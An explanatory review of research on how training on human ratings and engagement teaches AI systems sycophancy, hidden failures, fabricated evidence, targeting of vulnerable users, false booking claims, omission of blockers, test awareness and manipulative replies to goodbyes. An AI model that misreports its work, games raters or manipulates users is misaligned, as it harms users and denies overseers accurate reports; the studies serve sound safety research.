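Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied users outside the laboratory. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT for flattery. One, who relied on it for a startup, proposed ideas with obviously bad business logic, and it supported them all. Others asked the same question in two ways or compared ChatGPT with rival models. Users who noticed the flattery wrote instructions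 to make ChatGPT more critical, skipped over the compliments or switched to another product.

About 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and about 10% was positive, by a rough count based on word lists. Many of the people who valued it were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, and some said ChatGPT's validation helped them recognize abuse. Only about 1.3% of the discussion concerned a loss of trust. People who post about ChatGPT's flattery have already noticed it, so the forum can't be used to estimate how many users never do.

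### Flattery that nobody notices

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested flattery that was harder to spot. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted mistakes, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots were pleasant, and they behaved alike when the student's thinking was correct. When the student had a mistaken theory about the fault, one chatbot corrected it and the other endorsed it.

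Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, which was statistically no better than leaving the program alone. They asked both chatbots a similar number of misguided questions and relied on both about equally often, but the agreeing one led them to pursue mistaken ideas further.

The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, though they gave the correcting one higher marks for suggesting alternatives and for how much they felt they had improved. When interviewers asked whether the chatbots had differed, only 7 of the 24 students described anything related to agreeableness, and 12 noticed no difference. Several blamed themselves, including one who thought the session with the agreeing chatbot had gone badly because they had asked uninformed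 questions.

The study is small, and it shows that trust can stay the same while the quality of the help falls sharply, not that sycophancy lowers trust. Unchanged trust is worse for oversight, because a developer who collected these students' reliability ratings would have seen no sign that one chatbot was misleading them.

### What separates the two sets of results

How obvious the flattery was explains more of the disagreement between the studies than anything else. Trust fell when the flattery was crude, as with Carro's chatbot, or when it came with compliments, as in Sun and Wang's experiment. Trust held steady or rose when agreement looked like an ordinary opinion. This would also explain why some of the students in Bo's study said they were wary of agreeable chatbots in daily life, yet gave good marks to the agreeable one they used in the study.

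The task also matters, but people don't always reject flattery about facts and welcome it about themselves. The studies by Carro and Cheng fit that pattern, since Carro's participants wanted a fact and Cheng's wanted a view of their own behavior. But the students in Bo's study were debugging a program, which is also a factual task, and they didn't hold the chatbot responsible even though they could see their program's scores as they worked. Users apparently need to see that the result was bad and trace it back to the advice before they lose trust in a flattering chatbot.

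The control groups also differed. Carro's used standard ChatGPT, while Cheng's used a chatbot that condemned them. A flattering chatbot's ratings will look better compared with those of a condemning chatbot than with those of standard ChatGPT.

Higher stakes might make people more careful, or more eager for reassurance. We can't tell which from these experiments because none varied the stakes, and Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. A single experiment that varied visibility, task and stakes together would be more informative than another comparison of two chatbots.

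Evidence that users punish flattery gives developers only limited reassurance, because users punish the flattery they notice. Training on user approval would therefore remove effusive praise first and leave tactful agreement in place.

### Liking an answer and missing its errors

An assistant's pleasantness harms oversight when it raises the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones. If it raises every rating by the same amount, good answers still stand out from bad ones.

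Suppose a rater approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An approval is then three times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. The rater comes to like the assistant, and the rates rise to 95% and 50%. Approval is now only 1.9 times as likely for a right answer. In a batch of 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, the change looks like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 720 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
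| Wrong answers approved | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 11.6% |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 64% | 71% |

The last row is counterintuitive because a rejection is now a more reliable sign of an error. A rater who likes the assistant rejects an answer only when something is plainly wrong. A developer who reads the complaints would find them better founded and might conclude that feedback was working well, even though there are fewer complaints and raters have approved 40 more wrong answers.

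Two different changes could lie behind these numbers. The rater may have become more lenient, or may have become worse at telling right from wrong. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z\big(P(\text{approve} \mid \text{right})\big) - z\big(P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong})\big)$$

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Before, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.81, calculated from unrounded values. Afterward, it is 1.64 − 0 = 1.64, so the rater has become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If d′ had not changed, a rater lenient enough to approve 95% of right answers would have approved 44% of wrong ones. Leniency therefore accounts for 14 points of the 20-point rise in approval of wrong answers, and poorer discrimination accounts for the other 6.

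Developers can correct for raters' leniency if it affects all the answers being compared, for example by asking raters to pick the better of two answers written in the same manner. But they can't recover information that a rater never noticed.

Leniency also does harm when raters extend it to only one of the candidates. If a plain assistant is right 80% of the time and raters approve its answers at the original rates (90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones), they approve 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of its answers. If a charming assistant is right only 70% of the time but raters approve its answers at the higher rates (95% and 50%), they approve 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. A company that chose the assistant with the higher approval rate would choose the less accurate one.

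### Does a friendly manner hide mistakes?

The rates in this example are invented, and real ones would have to come from an experiment that isolates the effect of a friendly style. Researchers would plant errors in a set of answers, write a friendly and a neutral version of each with the same content, and have people rate the answers and mark the mistakes. None of the experiments described here did that. Bo and colleagues came closest, but their chatbots were equally friendly and differed in whether they endorsed mistakes.

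Research on related questions is mixed. Landy and Sigall's essay experiment suggests that people are less likely to notice poor work when its source is appealing. But in Cheng's first experiment, tone did not affect how participants judged their own conduct, and in a month-long trial, people liked relationship-seeking models more but did not rate them more helpful.

Some results point the other way. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, in which people rated humanlike assistants more favorably but were more likely to follow ones that sounded robotic. If people defer less to an assistant they like, they may accept fewer of its mistakes but also reject more of its good advice, so their ability to tell the two apart could improve or worsen.

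The effects on learning are also mixed. Wang and Deng (2026), in *When Warmth Hurts Learning*, varied how sociable an AI tutor was and how much agency it displayed. Sociability helped students remember the material, and agency helped them apply it to new problems, but a tutor with both qualities made them worse at applying it.

The evidence that agreement distorts judgment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that friendliness does. It is reasonable to infer from the halo effect that a warm manner alone makes people overlook an assistant's errors, but there is little direct evidence for this yet.

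## What models learn when raters cannot check the answer

A rater who isn't swayed by charm will still approve a wrong answer if nothing in it looks wrong. Suppose the café owner asks an assistant to compare her rent with rents nearby, and its search tool fails. The assistant could tell her that the search failed, or it could write that her rent is typical for the area. She sees only the reply. The false reply looks like finished work, so she is more likely to approve it, even though it doesn't flatter her and she has judged what she saw sensibly.

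Raters score what they see, so a well-hidden failure can score as high as a success, and an honest report of failure can score lower than either. The problem grows as assistants take on longer jobs, because more of the work happens out of sight. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight may never see the web pages it read or the error messages it received.

### A hidden error message

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't show it, and the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or skipped the step.

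The rater has to guess what happened and judge the guess. If s is what really happened, G(s) is how good it was for the user, O(s) is what the rater saw and B is the rater's belief about what lay behind it, then the apparent value is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\,[\,G(s')\,]$$

G_obs is the average value of everything the rater thinks might have happened. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs instead of G and trains the assistant to maximize G_obs.

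In an invented example, a working installation is worth 5, a skipped one 0, a failure with an error message −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user discovers it later. The installation works 60% of the time. When the log shows nothing, a trusting rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, while a suspicious rater thinks there is a 90% chance.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
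|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

Users are best served when the assistant reports its errors, but a trusting rater's choices train it to hide them. The rater will prefer a log that mentions no failure to one that reports a failure, unless they think at least five in six logs of the first kind are hiding one. Few people are that suspicious of software they have chosen to use. Training makes highly rated behavior more common, so the assistant can learn to hide errors without intending to deceive anyone.

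A rater's suspicion can cause a different problem. Lang and colleagues describe a second installation that normally produces no log output when everything works. If the rater suspects that no output means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. They call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They call the opposite fault, in which the assistant makes its work look better than it was, deceptive inflation.

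They proved that whenever this kind of training goes wrong, at least one of these faults is present. The argument is short. Let J be an assistant's true average value, J_obs its apparent value, E⁺ the average amount by which raters overestimate its work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

When RLHF favors one assistant over a truly better one, the favored assistant has a higher apparent value (J_obs) but a lower true value (J), so overestimation minus underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻) must be larger for it. Either raters overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less while it does worse work, which is overjustification. In the table, hiding errors lowers the true value by 0.4 and raises the apparent value by 1.5, and the resulting 1.9 increase in the gap between them is all overestimation.

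The theorem covers training that reaches its optimum with unlimited data, and it assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also applies to direct preference optimization, but it doesn't show how often real training goes wrong. If raters knew exactly how the assistant tended to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, their ratings would be right on average even if they didn't see the errors. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, although users who have been misled a few times would presumably get somewhat closer to it.

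Developers could also try to correct for what raters can't see. If they know what a rater believes after reading each log, they can search for the values that best explain the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this method in four small simulations. Ordinary RLHF found the best behavior in none of them, and the new method found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method failed in a version of the hidden-error example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can't tell from the ratings how the rater would value the two cases separately. With real people, developers would also have to find out what each rater believes.

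### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human raters on tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

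The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and they had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

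For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another with a task-specific reward model built from the judgments of people who had no time limit. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, they had noticed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This substitute reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

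RLHF made the models more convincing but barely more accurate.

| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Raters' errors overall, before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Raters' errors overall, after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

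With the task reward, raters did worse than if they had picked between the two answers at random. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after RLHF, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result either.

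Raters' comments help explain why the models fooled them. Before RLHF, the models also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was plausible. In one case, a rater agreed with the wrong answer because of economic statistics about open-access publishing that the model had made up.

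After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests. Incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the program from before RLHF passed 58% but failed the rater's first test.

The models earned approval by giving answers that were hard to fault. This isn't sycophancy, because the raters had stated no opinion for the models to agree with, and the models had no reason to praise them. A ban on flattery therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

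When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. The problem was therefore the gap between what was correct and what earned the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment made that gap wide. A 5,000-token passage is nearly 4,000 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so raters could not check an answer thoroughly in three minutes. For programming, the researchers deliberately built a reward that ignored most of the tests, whereas a company that had the full set would use it. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. The results are good evidence of what happens when raters can't check an answer, but they don't show how large the effect would be with expert raters or more time.

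Wen and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Similar probes had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. On the models trained with ordinary RLHF, the probe was little better than chance.

### Training on simulated thumbs

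Paid raters usually judge one answer, and the model knows nothing about them, whereas users tell it a good deal about themselves before they rate its answers. User ratings are also free and measure customer satisfaction, so companies have good reason to train on them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then updated the model with an algorithm that learns from single answers marked good or bad, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

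They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking travel | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
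| Advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user's good mood after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, which means earning approval by influencing or misleading the rater instead of doing the task well. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some of its advice about risky actions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the model could discover it only through chance variation in its own replies.

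The booking assistant was in nearly the same situation as the one that installed software. It called a tool and got an error, and the user couldn't see either the call or the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned the trip instead, asking, for example, whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also learned to ask for more details, as though it had never tried to book.

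A real traveler would find out at the airport, if not before, that the claim about the booking was false. By then the thumbs-up would already be in the training data, and the traveler might never return to change it. The model can therefore be rewarded for a false claim that satisfies the traveler for only a few minutes.

### When only 2% of users can be exploited

Most people who tell a therapist they are tempted to take drugs don't want encouragement, and many would rate it poorly. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rated responsible advice highly, but a minority, whose background notes described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement.

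Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still targeted these users without explicit descriptions of their gullibility when other details in their backgrounds set them apart.

Even such a small group matters, because a model can gain approval by treating it differently. In a simplified population of 1,000 users, 20 reward encouragement and 980 reward responsible advice. A model that encourages everyone gets 20 thumbs-up, one that advises everyone responsibly gets 980, and one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets all 1,000. Nothing in the ratings counts against the third model, and a developer who watched the average would see satisfaction rise from 98% to 100%.

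A model trained on anonymous raters can exploit only the weaknesses that most of them share. An assistant that remembers its users has far more information to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that personalization can then look the same from outside as a "backdoor", a harmful behavior that only certain inputs trigger.

The targeting also made the change hard to detect. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a standard test for toxic language. Many models scored about the same as before training, even when every simulated user in training had been exploitable. When only 2% of the users had been exploitable, the scores were the same as the original model's. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behavior, so the model answered them as it would answer the other 98% of users.

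The researchers let a model think in a private scratchpad before replying, after training it with a mix of users of whom 10% were exploitable. In the scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes openly considered manipulating users for their own benefit. A monitor might catch the open manipulation but could easily overlook a well-meant justification, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

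### Fixes that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that companies might well use. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when safety data made up three quarters of the data. But it did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

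They also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of the trip. Anyone can check whether a booking exists, but a doubtful remark about the weather looks like ordinary advice, so it passed the filter. Training had produced the best-rated behavior that the filter couldn't detect as harmful.

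In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the models still became harmful because they learned from the borderline cases it let through. A slightly too supportive reply may do no damage in itself, but a model trained on thousands of them can learn that being supportive is rewarded in general.

### How far the simulation reaches

All the raters in these experiments were simulated users played by small models, whose instructions largely determined what they would reward. Williams and colleagues note that repeated deployment to real users would have been expensive, and that exposing people to a chatbot that encourages drug use would have raised ethical problems. In the advice setting, simulated users who tried the harmful activity always tended to enjoy it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

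The study therefore can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. It shows that if even a few do, and their messages distinguish them from other users, training on ratings can teach a model to identify them. The booking result depends less on assumptions about unusual users, because no user could see the tool's error and almost anyone would prefer a successful booking to a failed one.

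The same harmful behaviors emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Those models are still small by current standards. A more capable model could be better at recognizing vulnerable users or at following its safety training. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce more manipulation than training on one or two turns. More reliable methods for training on long conversations could change that.

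### Omissions in newer models

Models that work for hours on their own have more opportunities to gloss over a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When challenged, the model found that its script had been given the expected answer.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The card's overview, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

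The omissions resemble the booking assistant's silence about its failed tool. A rater who reads only the report would probably prefer one that leaves out the missing file, because it looks more complete. But OpenAI has not traced the omissions to training on human approval, and other explanations fit at least as well.

One possibility is that the models learned to satisfy AI graders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests something like this in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describing Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. He also found that most user feedback on the model was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Astra is therefore a poor example of a model that became dishonest by becoming likable. However, a missing sentence can mislead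 an AI grader that reads only the final report as easily as it can mislead a person.

Deception has sometimes fallen from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put its rate in real traffic at 1.6% for GPT-5.2, down from 7.7% for the previous model. OpenAI also tests for deception directly instead of relying on general sycophancy tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". The company found the increase in GPT-6.2's omissions before users did, and has since added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce them.

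Such tests are only useful if a model behaves the same way in them as it does in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, so it may fail to mention obstacles more often than the test results suggest.

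## How companion apps optimize for engagement

Ratings, rankings and votes require someone to judge an answer, but a company can also train a model on what users do next, which costs almost nothing to record. Companion apps have a strong reason to do this because their revenue from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising tends to grow when users stay longer.

An engagement objective rewards an assistant when the user sends another message or returns to the app. People keep writing when they enjoy a conversation, but also when they are confused, annoyed, curious or too polite to leave. If an assistant shows the café owner her monthly shortfall in one reply, she may close the app and rework her budget. If it answers with a vague remark and a question, she has to write again. She might rate the first reply higher, but an objective based on message count would reward the second more.

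### Chai's reward for the next message

On the companion app Chai, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company turned its users' behavior into training labels. Each chatbot reply in a past conversation received a label y, and a reward model learned to predict it:

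$$R(\text{reply}) = P(y = 1 \mid \text{reply, conversation so far})$$

In the main version, the label y is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and 0 otherwise. With K = 2, a conversation of ten exchanges yields eight replies labeled 1 followed by two labeled 0. The labels don't distinguish users who left because they were bored from those who left to catch a train. They are also easy to collect, and the team gathered 50 million partial conversations.

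For the chatbot, the team fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The reward model picked the best of four candidate replies to each message. The team gave separate groups of new users different reward models for 30 days and compared their retention with that of a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
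|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a replacement reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have returned on day 30, a 30.3% increase means that about 13 did.

Rewarding replies that kept users writing lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Rewarding replies after which users didn't press "retry", a signal closer to a judgment of the reply, doubled the gain in retention but barely lengthened conversations. Combining the two signals gave the highest retention, but the margins of error, about 4.5 points on each figure, are too wide to show that the combination beat the retry signal alone. A company that wants users to still be subscribed in a month therefore has some reason to reward replies that users accept, as well as replies that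 they answer.

Users' star ratings were a poor guide to engagement. Users gave four stars, the top rating, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, while models trained to predict at least two or three stars lengthened them by 9% to 10%. The replies people rate highest may not be the ones that keep them writing, but a reward model also learns little from a rating that most rated replies receive.

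Other companies' data show the same split between long conversations and return visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the people who had the longest conversations with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, started fewer conversations. This is a correlation, and the two groups may have wanted different things. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai's researchers used another measure, the average time spent per visiting user, because retention "may not perfectly align" with what they cared about.

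None of these measures shows whether a chatbot told the truth or left anyone better off, and Irvine and colleagues tested neither. Their experiment is good evidence that a company can raise retention using user behavior alone as the reward signal, but they did not analyze which kinds of reply the reward model favored.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

Under such a reward, wishing a user good night after they say goodbye usually counts as a failure, because the user doesn't write back. If a reply gets the user to send two more messages, it counts as a success, whatever their reason for sending them. Training on these labels could teach a companion to resist goodbyes without anyone at the company intending it.

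*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular apps respond when users say goodbye. The researchers first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six apps and say it was leaving after four exchanges. They collected and classified 200 replies from each app.

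Five of the apps answered users' goodbyes with some form of emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did so, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Flourish focuses on mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to more than its shareholders.

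The audit can't show that engagement training produced these replies. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, although its researchers had published a training method that rewards such replies. Chai may have changed its training by 2025. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team talked to randomly picked popular characters. Some of these characters may be written to be possessive, and users may have chosen them for that reason.

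The manipulative replies fell into six groups. The most common suggested that the user was leaving too soon (34%). Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%).

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such replies by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

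| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative lines kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper reports an increase of "up to 14×", but the baseline was close to zero, and the most effective line added about 80 seconds and three or four short messages. In statistical models of why people stayed, curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative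 line, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it. For example, one participant offered to come back after eight in the evening when the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity by about 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change enjoyment. A company that counted only messages would have recorded the hint as a success.

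Participants' intent to leave the app rose sharply after the clinging and coercive lines but not after the hint, which had kept people longest. A company that tested these lines and tracked complaints and cancellations would probably drop those lines and keep the hint, much as training on approval removes effusive praise first and leaves tactful agreement. When the researchers asked directly, participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but usage figures and cancellations would not have shown this.

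Some of these lines are also dishonest. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot claims to have taken a selfie that day, which never happened. "I exist solely for you" is false when the model is talking to many people at once. A user who has chosen a fictional character may take such lines as part of the story, and a novelist isn't lying when a character begs someone to stay. That defense is weaker when the user has stepped out of the story to say they have to go, because the line can then influence a real decision.

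### A month with a relationship-seeking model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is a study that followed people for four weeks. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, studied relationship-seeking behavior, which means acting like a friend or partner. In the study, this behavior included humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the bond.

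They controlled this behavior by steering, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotions in Claude. If h is the model's activity at one layer and v is the pattern for relationship-seeking, the steered model continues from

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The team learned the steering vector v from thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one reserved reply, and applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They used five strengths: λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced similar styles, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models barely changed.

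The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of the five strengths. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy. Within each group, half used a model that remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten of the people who started the study completed the month.

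The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two reserved ones. The last three rows show measurements from the end of the month, and the other rows show averages over the month. All the scales run from 0 to 100 except mood, for which the difference is in percentage points.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
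| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing the model as more friend than tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The trial measured engagement through ratings, which reflect how likable a model was rather than how much people used it. Participants earned a fixed wage for turning up every day, so the trial can't show which model they would have returned to unpaid.

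Users didn't rate the more likeable models as more helpful, either at the start or later. This is reassuring, because if a pleasant manner had improved users' other judgments, as it did for Nisbett and Wilson's lecturer, the helpfulness ratings should have risen too. A developer would have seen a clear advantage for relationship-seeking when asking users whether they had liked a conversation, but not when asking only whether it had helped.

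Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, while the most intense version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Typical models released in 2025 scored about the same as λ = 0.28, already partway to the peak. A company that tuned this trait by users' ratings would therefore settle on a moderate level, where the trait doesn't seem excessive but attachment is strongest.

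Making the model more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Both values lie outside the range used in the trial, but the score rose steadily between them, so participants with the friendlier versions were probably also agreed with more often. The trial can't separate how much they liked the friendliness from how much they liked being agreed with.

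### First impressions and lasting approval

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the reserved models rose by 0.19.

Most preference data come from single conversations, which is when relationship-seeking models look best. A developer who compared them with plainer models only on the first day would have estimated their lead at almost three times what it was after a month. The relationship-seeking models were still ahead at the end, so a company choosing by appeal would have picked them even after a longer test.

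Attachment, however, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. This separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Over the same weeks, participants felt less understood by the model, and this decline was also steeper for the relationship-seeking versions.

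Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but people can want something they no longer like, as when someone keeps opening a social media feed they have stopped enjoying. Approval ratings measure liking, while an engagement objective rewards wanting, so a product optimized for engagement can make users want it more even as they like it less.

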